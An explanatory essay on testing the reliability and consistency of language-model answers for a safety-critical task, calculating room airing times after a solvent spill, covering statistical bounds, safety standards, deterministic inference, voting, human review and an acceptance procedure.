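A reliability figure includes every failure covered by the definition, while safety concerns the failures that could do serious harm. As Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out, a system can have either property without the other. A model that added an hour to every airing time would be unreliable because every answer would be wrong, but it would be safe because nobody would go in while the vapour was still there. A model that gave the right time in 9,999 answers out of 10,000, but once told the technician to go straight in, would be very reliable. Whether it was safe enough would depend on how many people asked and whether they carried gas meters.

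The same statistics apply to both properties, and only the definition of failure changes. A tester can therefore use one set of replies to make two claims, one about answers outside the acceptable range and one about critical errors alone. The second claim matters more to the technician but is harder to support, because critical errors should be rarer.

### What disagreement reveals about error

Suppose that a question has one right answer and a model gives two different answers to it. They can't both be right, so at least one is wrong. Let d be the share of pairs of answers that disagree and e the share of answers that are wrong. Every pair that disagrees contains at least one wrong answer out of two, so

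e ≥ d/2.

For example, in 20 runs of each of five phrasings of the ventilation question, pairs of answers to different phrasings disagreed about 36% of the time, so at least 18% of the answers had to be wrong. The actual error rate was 20%, close to this minimum because two answers that agreed were nearly always both right.

This bound needs no answer key, so it is useful for logged questions that no expert has worked through. It holds only if the tester judges disagreement by the same standard as error. If 26.4 and 27.0 minutes are both acceptable answers, counting them as a disagreement makes the bound invalid, as does a faulty paraphrase that changes the right answer. A refusal is not a wrong answer, so the tester should either leave pairs with a refusal out of d or define e as the share of responses that are not correct, including refusals.

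The bound can also be far below the actual error rate. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, models chose different options across six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. At least one of the six answers to each of those questions must have been wrong, so the error rate was at least 2.5% to 5%. The actual error rates of the 34 models ranged from 13% to 76%.

Agreement sets no upper limit on the error rate e. The model that always answers 11.4 minutes has a d of zero and an e of 100%, so a tester still needs an answer key to show that errors are rare.

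### How many failure-free answers a claim needs

Suppose that a tester draws n questions at random from the operational profile and the model gets all of them right. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, the tester needs 299 correct answers in a row, and to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, about 30,000. If one answer is wrong, the first claim needs 473 trials instead of 299. If the developers then fix the fault, the tester has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

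The international standard IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in industry, helps interpret such numbers. It sets four safety integrity levels, each with a range for the average probability that a safety function fails dangerously when it is needed.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Failure-free trials needed to show that the rate is below the top of the band |
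|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

These bands apply only to functions that act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. For busier functions, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and even at level 1, the lowest, the rate must stay below 1 in 100,000 hours. If technicians asked the model one question an hour, it would have to make dangerous errors on fewer than 1 question in 100,000 to meet that limit. Showing that would take about 300,000 failure-free trials. Even then, the trials alone wouldn't earn the system a level, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and check it.

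Most stability tests are much too small for claims like these. If a model answered 60 questions in five phrasings each and all 300 replies were right, the upper bound on its failure rate would be between 1% and 5%, depending on how strongly replies to the same question are correlated.

The reliability claim also depends on the grader. If the grader accepts three-quarters of wrong answers, it catches only one failure in four, so 299 apparent successes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 4 in 100.

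A good stability result can still save work. If a test shows that typing errors and the order of the facts make no difference, the tester can send one wording of each question and test more rooms, fans and vapours instead. This applies only to the kinds of changes that the test included.

### From a failure rate to a number of failures

A small failure rate can still produce many failures when people use a model often. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, models this with an idea from electronics, where engineers run components under stress to make rare faults appear sooner. The method sends one prompt to a model many times and treats each reply as an independent trial, like the toss of a biased coin. The share of replies that fail estimates the failure probability p, and for Q queries

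expected failures = Q × p.

If a model fails on 1 question in 1,000 and technicians ask 200 questions a day, they will get a wrong answer about once every five days. But an estimate of p from one prompt applies only to that prompt. To predict failures for a whole site, a tester has to average p over the operational profile.

Broadwater found that the estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs of each prompt. That is enough to measure frequent failures, but a settled estimate of zero is not strong evidence of reliability. After 50 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%.

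The paper also warns that repeated runs may be correlated, for example because they share a server, which would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. Correlation in real use causes a similar problem. Suppose a model fails on 1% of rooms, and fails every time someone asks about one of those rooms. If technicians ask 100 questions about 100 different rooms, the chance of no failures is 37%. If they ask 20 questions about each of five rooms, the chance is 95%, but if there are any failures, there are at least 20. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, so the formula gives the right average but doesn't show the difference that an employer would care about.

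### Combining evidence from several kinds of question

Technicians ask about more than airing times, and a tester will have plenty of results for some kinds of question and few for others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues offer a method for this case, called HIP-LLM (for "hierarchical imprecise probability"). It works as follows:

1. The tester sorts the tasks into domains and subdomains. A hygienist's domains might be ventilation calculations and summaries of regulations, and the first might contain airing times and fan sizes. The method treats the success rates of different domains as unrelated, and those within a domain as related, because they probably depend on the same skills.
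2. The tester puts questions from each subdomain to the language model and counts the correct answers.
3. The method assumes that the success rates within a domain come from one shared distribution, with a typical rate μ and a number ν for how tightly the subdomains cluster around it. A subdomain with ten results then leans heavily on its neighbours, while one with thousands depends mostly on its own.
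4. The tester states a *prior*, a distribution that describes what they believed about μ and ν before the test. Because two careful people could choose different priors, the tester gives ranges for its settings instead of single values. The method repeats the calculation across those ranges and keeps the lowest and highest results.
5. The tester weights each subdomain by its share of the domain's use, and each domain by its share of all use. The weighted average is the overall success rate.
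6. The method raises that rate to the power n to get the chance of n future tasks without a failure, again as a lower and an upper bound.

The fourth step has the largest effect when data are scarce. In a simplified case with one subdomain, suppose an assessor expects a success rate between 80% and 90% and gives that belief the weight of 30 to 100 earlier observations. After 97 correct answers in 100 questions, the estimated success rate is between 88.5% and 95.4%, depending on the prior, and the chance of getting all of the next ten questions right is between 30% and 63%. After 970 correct answers in 1,000, the range for the next ten narrows to between 63% and 72%. An ordinary analysis with one prior would give a single figure in each case, and readers could not see how much of it came from the assessor's opinion.

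The paper's method is more convincing than its results. The researchers applied it to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using two sets of programming tasks and two sets of reading questions, and some of the figures conflict. GPT-4o's overall success rate works out to about 68% from the printed scores and weights, but the text gives every model 80% or more. In a simulation with large samples, some of the printed medians lie outside their 90% intervals, which is impossible. The weights came from the sizes of the test sets, not from real use. A tester can adopt the steps, but the paper is not a sound basis for choosing between models.

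#### The assumption of fresh sessions

HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers met this assumption in their main tests by sending each question as a separate request. It fails when a technician asks a second question in the same conversation, when the system remembers past conversations, or when a model works through steps that each depend on the last. Earlier questions can matter a good deal, as Zhang and colleagues found when they gave GPT-5.4 a history of 20 other questions.

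Software engineers treat a nuclear protection system's whole stream of sensor readings as one demand that the system either handles or doesn't, because each reading is closely related to the one before. A tester can do the same with conversations and count one as a failure if any answer in it is dangerously wrong. The conversations can then serve as independent trials, even though the answers within each one are related, but the test requires more graded answers. If a typical conversation has five questions, supporting a claim that fewer than 1 conversation in 100 fails takes 299 conversations and about 1,500 graded answers.

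Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also put 300 reading questions to a model in one session without resetting it, until it was carrying about 200 kilobytes of earlier text. To represent the effect, they raised the assumed success rate on those questions from 91.5% to 94.0% and then 94.5%. The bounds shifted smoothly, and the researchers concluded that their results were robust to memory. But adjusting the success rate changes only the average and doesn't represent failures that occur together, which make a bound based on independent trials too narrow.

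### Measuring reliability without a single probability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton University, argues that it is too early to apply the classical definition to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and databases. It gives three reasons. First, it is often unclear what counts as a failure, because an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way. Second, there is no fixed operational profile, because nobody can list in advance the web pages and instructions that an agent will meet. Third, the conditions keep changing as the surrounding software and the users change.

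The researchers therefore measure several aspects of an agent's behaviour instead of one probability. They draw four dimensions from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and split them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar use of resources |
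| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its success? | Accuracy of the confidence figures, ability to tell successes from failures, a combined score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance with rules, severity of harm |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. The other has 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking, left after 24 tasks with errors were removed. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and also received five paraphrases of each instruction.

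Over 24 months of releases, the agents became much more accurate, but their overall reliability score improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on customer service and very small on research tasks. Newer models were better at judging their own chance of success and broke fewer rules. Whether an agent succeeded still varied between identical runs, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but their sensitivity to reworded instructions differed widely.

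Two of the metrics show why such scores can't replace a failure rate. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Three successes in five runs score 0.04, while five successes score 1. Five failures also score 1, so a stable but wrong agent gets the top score. The score for reworded instructions is the accuracy on paraphrases divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The five rooms in the earlier scoring example would score 1 because accuracy was 60% on both, although the results for three of the rooms changed with the wording.

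The overall score is an average of the first three dimensions, so it is not the probability of any event. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. They present the metrics as a first step toward proper definitions of failure and operating conditions.

#### Will better models make these metrics unnecessary?

One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, since a model that is always right is always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but say that current models are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep writing harder tests as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same score can fail differently. Users can avoid giving a model the tasks it fails on if those tasks are identifiable and always the same, but not if it fails on different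 tasks each time.

The reply is strong for agents with open-ended work, but weaker for a narrow technical task. Harder tests don't make the ventilation question harder, and a model could come close to perfect on it. The bound e ≥ d/2 also means that d can't exceed 2e, so a model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers can disagree with itself in at most 2 pairs out of 1,000. A separate stability score would add little for such a model. But someone would first have to show that the error rate is that low, which takes about 3,000 failure-free trials from the right operational profile. Until then, a stability test is an easy way to catch a false claim.

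The slow progress the study found may not apply to technical answers either. Its agents took many actions in each task, so a small difference early on could change everything that followed, whereas a question about an airing time takes only one reply. Mikaelson and colleagues tested single choices and found that stability generally improved from one generation of models to the next.

The study's three reasons for setting aside the classical definition are also weaker for a narrow task. An employer who limits a tool to airing times can define a dangerous answer exactly and estimate the operational profile from logs. The employer can also fix the model version and require a new conversation for every question. A claim about "technical questions" in general would face all three problems.

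### What standards and the law require

Established safety standards ask for more than a low failure rate. Rabanser and colleagues summarise several of them. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires explicit operating conditions and extensive evidence that the software behaves predictably. ISO/PAS 21448, for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when every component works as designed, for instance because a sensor can't see well enough. That is close to the situation of a language model that gives a wrong airing time with nothing broken. IEC 61508 links its levels to the quality of the design process and to how well a system detects its own faults, as well as to failure probabilities. (The study's summary table gives the limit for level 4 as 1 in 100,000, but that is the bottom of the band, and the limit is 1 in 10,000.)

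These other requirements exist because testing alone can't support the strictest targets. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through operation alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years of flight. Engineers therefore also use evidence about the design, such as a review of every line of code. Nobody can yet review the billions of numbers inside a language model this way, so a reliability claim about a model depends much more on testing, and the number of trials limits how strong the claim can be.

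Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from their interaction with people. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A provider could reasonably use a stability test as part of its evidence, but the article doesn't specify a passing score, a failure rate, a number of trials or a test with reworded questions.

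These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the supply of gas or electricity, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. A general chatbot that a technician asks about ventilation would probably fall into neither group, but software that controlled the fan as a safety component of a machine might well fall into the second.

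## Reducing instability and acting on it

Some of the variation in a model's answers comes from things an employer can hold constant, such as the model version. Dealing with the rest means changing the question, the model or the way people use its answers.

### Fixing the version, the settings and the question

Companies often give each version of a model a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, the version of GPT-5 that Romanou and colleagues tested. Software for technicians should request the dated name, so that the model can't change without notice. The employer should also fix the system prompt, the temperature (where the company allows it) and the amount of reasoning, and start a new conversation for every question. An employer that runs the model on its own servers should also keep the hardware the same, because changing the number or version of graphics processors can change its replies,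 according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

A question template removes most of the variation in wording. The technician fills in a form with the room's volume, the airflow, and the starting and target concentrations, then ticks boxes to confirm that the fan brings in clean air, the air is well mixed and no liquid remains. The software inserts these entries into the same sentences every time. The form also has no field for the pasted email that caused most of the failures in the invented test with five phrasings.

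However, a form covers only the questions its designer foresaw. A badly worded template also affects every user, so the employer should compare several templates and measure the chosen one on new runs.

### Making the same prompt give the same answer

Even with all of this fixed, a busy server can still change an answer at temperature zero by changing the order in which it adds the model's numbers. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, for example, and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

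Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. It showed that the main cause of instability isn't a race between processor cores, a common explanation in which the order of additions depends on which core finishes first. The result did change when the same row of numbers was processed in a larger batch. With few requests, the software splits each long sum among several cores to keep them busy, but with many, it gives each core whole sums, which changes the order of the additions.

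The company solved this by making the order independent of the batch size. For matrix multiplication, its software uses the same method at every batch size. For attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, the software cuts the text into pieces of a fixed size. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas the usual software might cut it into two pieces or four, depending on how busy the processor is. With these changes, the prompt about Richard Feynman that had produced 80 different texts produced the same text all 1,000 times.

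The first version took 55 seconds to run a test batch that normally took 26, or 42 seconds after some improvements. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes this as a loss of throughput of about 61.5%, but that is the increase in running time from 26 to 42 seconds, and throughput fell by 38%. It adds that the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, later cut the overhead to about 34%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. The slowdown is shrinking, though. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes.

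An employer should still test any setting labelled "deterministic". In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, by comparing the scores that a model gave to every possible next token. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. Many of these differences are too small to change the text, but some could change which token the model picks when the top scores are nearly equal.

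Deterministic software doesn't make a model less sensitive to wording. The definition Qin and colleagues use requires identical results only for identical prompts, so a deterministic system can still answer 26.3 minutes to one wording and 11.4 to another. They note that such a system can also produce incorrect output. If the model answers 11.4 minutes to a given prompt, it will do so every time, and repeating the prompt will no longer reveal a problem. The main benefit of determinism is that investigators can reproduce a bad answer exactly after an incident.

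### Handing over calculations and facts

A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes, which made up most of GPT-5.4's new errors on hard exam questions in the nonsense-text tests. But it doesn't prevent a model from using the wrong formula. A model that mistakenly enters 6 × log₁₀ 80 will still get a wrong answer, 11.4 minutes.

A tool built for the task can prevent that mistake too. It accepts four quantities with their units and applies the ventilation formula, so the model only has to pick out the quantities. The tool should also require an input for whether the fan brings in clean air, and return no result if it doesn't. Otherwise it will return 26.3 minutes for a fan that only recirculates the vapour. Someone has to write and check a separate tool for each kind of question, and a fault in a tool affects every answer that relies on it.

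Facts such as exposure limits can come from documents instead of the model's memory. A search program then selects the passages that the model reads, as in the natural-hazards study by Shomee and colleagues. Rewording a question can change which passages are selected, and therefore the facts behind the answer. Suppose the current safety sheet for a solvent gives a limit of 50 ppm, an old one gives 100 ppm, and the site aims for half the limit. A technician who uses the chemical name might get the current sheet and an answer of 26.3 minutes, while a colleague who uses the trade name might get the old sheet and 22.1 minutes.

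Removing old documents reduces instability. For exposure limits, an exact lookup in one approved table is safer than a search. To find the source of the remaining instability, a tester can run each set of wordings twice, first with the same passages supplied every time and then with the search switched on. The first run shows how much the answers vary because of the model alone, and the second shows how much variation users will see.

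### Cleaning up and refining the question

Where a form is too restrictive, software can clean up the technician's message before the model answers it. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) used one prompt to repair damaged questions and another to guide the answer. Adding plausible but irrelevant information to six sets of arithmetic problems lowered average accuracy from 84.3% to 58.9%, and using the two prompts raised it to 74.0%. On questions with typing errors, the prompts raised average accuracy from 77.5% to 82.2%.

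Tidying can also make answers less accurate. On one set of addition and subtraction problems in which lookalike symbols had replaced some letters, the method lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 82.5%. Software for technicians should therefore check that the tidied question keeps every number and unit, and show it to the technician before the model answers.

Prompt refinement adds detail to the question. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) first studied which prompts give steady results. They took 12,000 instructions, had a model write ten variants of each, and collected replies to all 132,000 prompts. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores also had steadier scores, which the researchers call a "scaling law". This link is partly arithmetic, because scores that average 95 out of 100 have little room to vary. Some variants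 also added vague words such as "roughly", which can change what the user is asking for.

Prompts with high, steady scores tended to contain technical terms and explicit instructions such as "compare and contrast". The researchers built a program that adds such terms and instructions to prompts, and tested it on 2,000 samples for each of six task types. The table shows the judge's scores for four of the task types.

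| Task | Average score, before → after | Standard deviation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Mathematical calculation | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

The paper's headline figure is a 40.7% reduction in the standard deviation of Rouge-L for code. Rouge-L measures text overlap, so this doesn't mean 40.7% fewer errors. In health and medicine, the answers became much more consistent and slightly worse. Xie and colleagues consider that a good trade-off in a safety-critical field, but accuracy made up only 30% of the judge's score, so the results don't show whether dangerous answers became rarer.

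Refinement can also take choices away from the user. In one of the paper's examples, a request to sort a list becomes a request for a particular sorting method. A program that added "assume that the air is well mixed" to a technician's message would make the answers more consistent by hiding a question the technician should have considered.

#### Letting the model rephrase the question

Faghih and colleagues tried a simpler method called self-paraphrasing. The model writes several versions of the question, reads them all, and then gives one answer. They tested it on short factual questions with seven models, four of which appear in the table. The last column shows the share of attempted answers that were correct, calculated from the published figures.

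| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |

The shares of correct and wrong answers both rose for six of the seven models, which the researchers report as an improvement because of the rise in correct answers. GPT-3.5 gave about three more correct answers per 100 questions and almost 29 more wrong ones, mainly because it stopped declining to answer. GPT-4o, the seventh model, attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of those right. A technician is usually better off with "I don't know" than with a wrong airing time, so by that standard GPT-4o improved,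 while GPT-3.5 became more dangerous.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Unlike the methods so far, consistency training changes the model itself so that it gives the same answer to different wordings of a question. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) does this without an answer key. The model first answers several wordings of each training question. If more than half of the answers agree, the method treats the majority answer as correct and trains the model to give it for every wording. An extra term in the training moves the model's less confident answers towards its more confident ones.

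The researchers tested two small models, each with about three billion parameters, on 11 sets of classification questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, agreement between answers to different wordings rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points and the average F1 score by 8.9, so the majority answer was often a useful guide. The gains also held for wordings not used in training.

The method fails when the majority is wrong. In one of the 11 sets, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On that set, Llama-3.2-3B's agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1%, but its F1 score fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Qwen's agreement also rose while its score fell.

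This could happen with the ventilation question if a model gives 11.4 minutes for three wordings and the correct 26.3 for the other two. Training toward the majority answer would teach the model to give 11.4 every time, which would raise pairwise agreement from 40% to 100% but reduce accuracy from 40% to zero. It would also remove the disagreement that might have warned a user. Developers who use consistency training should therefore measure accuracy against an answer key before and after, and include control variants to catch a model that has learned to repeat itself.

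### Voting and common-cause failure

A safety engineer who doesn't trust a single sensor can install several and act on the majority. Software can do the same with a model's answers by collecting five and choosing the most common one. Suppose that each answer is wrong with probability e, that the errors are independent, and that all wrong answers give the same wrong number. The chance of a wrong majority is

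10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵.

With e = 10%, the vote is wrong about 0.9% of the time. If the wrong answers differ from one another, it is wrong even less often, because the correct answer can win with only two votes.

Errors from one model are rarely independent, however. A *common-cause failure* is one fault that makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. Here it could be a wrong formula the model learned in training, an outdated safety sheet or a mistake in the template. Suppose that half of each answer's error probability is shared. On 5% of questions, a common cause makes all five answers wrong. On the rest, each answer is wrong independently 5.3% of the time, which keeps the total for each answer at 10%. The chance of a wrong majority is then

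0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 5.1%.

Almost all of this comes from the shared errors, so even 500 votes would still be wrong about 5% of the time.

Faghih and colleagues' results show that errors on different wordings of a question can be far from independent. On school arithmetic, GPT-4.1 got 10.3% of answers wrong, averaged over about nine wordings of each question. If the errors had been independent, a majority of the answers to a question would have been wrong about 0.1% of the time, but this happened for 6.4% of questions. Faulty paraphrases or mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the 6.4%. The researchers took the majority of the grades (right or wrong). A vote on the numerical answers might do slightly better if the wrong answers differed from one another.

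A vote would still help a user whose wording was only average, cutting the error rate from 10.3% to 6.4%. It rarely helped when questions were already well worded. Across 13 models and four sets of questions, the majority answer was more accurate than the answer to the original wording in only 8 of the 52 combinations and less accurate in 39. A clear template may therefore achieve as much as a vote with a fifth of the computation.

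A vote also works better across different wordings than across repeated runs of the same wording. In the invented test, the model was right in 25% of runs when the technician pasted an email above the question. A majority vote over five runs of that prompt would be right only about 10% of the time, because a vote makes the more common result even more common. A majority vote over one run of each of the five phrasings would be right about 99% of the time.

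Using different models may remove more of the shared errors. When Zhang and colleagues added nonsense text to exam questions, each model did worse on an almost entirely different set of questions. But models can still share a misconception from similar training data or read the same outdated sheet.

For airing times, the employer could also take the longest of the five answers instead of the most common. If errors were independent, all five answers would be too short only once in 100,000 questions, even if every error made the time too short. If half of the error probability were shared, all five would still be too short about 5% of the time. Taking the longest answer would also waste the technician's time whenever one answer was far too long.

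### Sending disagreements to a person

When the answers disagree, the software can send the question to a hygienist instead of choosing one answer. For example, if 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the software flags 60 of the wrong answers and 90 of the correct ones, the hygienist has 150 answers to check, and 40 wrong answers are missed.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
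| Flagged for review | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 | 4.7% |
| All answers | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The hygienist checks 150 answers and can correct up to 60 errors, whereas a random sample of 150 would contain only about 15 errors. But 40 errors still reach technicians, all on questions the model answered consistently.

Faghih and colleagues didn't test this kind of review, but their published figures allow an estimate. On school arithmetic, GPT-4.1 got 6.0% of the original questions wrong, and the original grade differed from the majority grade on 3.1% of them. The original and majority accuracies were only 0.4 points apart, so the original answer must have been wrong and the majority right on about 1.3% of questions, with the reverse on about 1.8%. A reviewer who checked every mismatch would have found about 22% of the errors, and 4.8% of the unflagged answers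 would still have been wrong. Across all 13 models, the same calculation gives 12% to 37% of errors found, well below the 60% in the invented example.

Real software would find somewhat more, because it would compare the answers themselves and so also flag two different wrong numbers. It could flag any disagreement between wordings, however small, but for GPT-4.1 that would mean checking about 15% of the questions instead of 3%.

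The reviewer can miss errors too. If the hygienist corrects only 45 of the 60 flagged errors, 55 wrong answers remain in use. A note that "five out of five answers agree" could make a reviewer less careful with the errors that voting can't catch. For a short calculation, the hygienist can work out the time before seeing the model's answer. The employer can also test the review by adding known errors to the queue, some with five matching answers and some with conflicting ones, and comparing how many of each the reviewer catches. The reviewer should also check a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many errors the software missed.

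### An acceptance procedure for an airing-time assistant

Before technicians use an assistant, the employer should decide and write down what they may use it for, what failure rate is acceptable and when to withdraw it. The procedure for the ventilation question could have six steps.

1. **Define the use.** Technicians at one site use the form to ask for airing times, in a new conversation each time. The target is 25 ppm and the exposure limit is 50 ppm. They take a gas reading before they enter.
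2. **Set limits by consequence.** The limits should be stricter for errors that could hurt someone, with separate limits for times that are too short and times that are too long.
3. **Run a stability test first.** A few hundred replies to reworded questions, control variants and unanswerable questions will reveal many faults at little cost. If a technician leaves the clean-air box unticked, the assistant should say that waiting may not help.
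4. **Test the whole system.** The test should include the form, the calculator, the document search and any vote or review, because each can add or remove errors.
5. **Retest after every change.** This includes changes to the model, the template, the documents and the software that runs the model.
6. **Monitor the assistant in use, and withdraw it if it crosses a limit.**

The table gives possible limits for the second step. The last column shows the most failures the employer can see in 3,000 independent trials and still have 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below the limit.

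| Outcome | For the 60 cubic metre room | Limit | Most failures in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: the room is still above 50 ppm | Less than 22.1 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Serious: the room is between 27.5 and 50 ppm, or a necessary condition is missing | 22.1 to 25.7 minutes, or no mention of mixing | 1 in 100 | 20 |
| Minor: the time is more than an hour too long | More than 86.3 minutes | 5% | About 130 |
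| Abstention: no usable answer to a complete question | "I can't help with that" | 10% | About 270 |

A single limit of 5% for all wrong answers would be unsafe, because an assistant could meet it and still give more than 100 answers that sent technicians in too early. A limit on the average error would be worse, because waiting times that were too long would cancel out those that were too short.

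The form makes a test of 3,000 trials practical because the wording no longer varies. A program can generate 3,000 rooms with volumes, airflows and concentrations like those in past spills, calculate the right answers and grade the times the model gives. A hygienist only has to check a sample of the replies for missing conditions. If technicians could type freely, the test would need thousands of realistic messages.

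When the company releases a new model version, the employer can start by running both the old and new versions on 300 new rooms. One critical error by the new version is enough to reject it. If it makes none, the employer can claim only that it makes fewer than 1 critical error in 100, so technicians should stay on the old version until the new one has passed the full 3,000 trials. Companies eventually retire old versions, so the employer also needs a plan for when the approved one is no longer available.

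Once the assistant is in use, the software can send it ten questions with known answers each day. If the rate of critical errors rose to 5%, these questions would have a 40% chance of detecting the rise on the first day and a 79% chance within three days. A much smaller rise could go unnoticed for months, so the gas readings matter more. A technician who waits 11.4 minutes will find the meter at about 298 ppm instead of 25. The meter doesn't depend on the model's training, the template or the safety sheets, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the assistant. It can also detect problems that no test of the model can find, such as a worn fan or poor mixing.

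The employer should also record how often answers disagree. An increase suggests that the questions or the model have changed. A sudden fall could be an improvement, but it could also mean that the model now repeats the same errors, so the employer should test accuracy again.

The employer could withdraw the assistant after one critical error in use, a critical error on a known-answer question, or evidence that technicians have stopped taking gas readings. Whether a single error should be enough depends on how often people use the assistant. If it answers ten questions a week and makes one critical error in 1,000 answers, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one in a year. Errors would be more frequent at a busier site, so the employer might need to set a stricter limit from the start and run many more trials to support it.

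Technicians also need another way to get an airing time when the assistant is withdrawn. The form already collects every number in the formula, so a spreadsheet can do the calculation. The employer might reasonably use the spreadsheet for this question all the time and keep the language model for reading untidy messages and prompting for missing facts.
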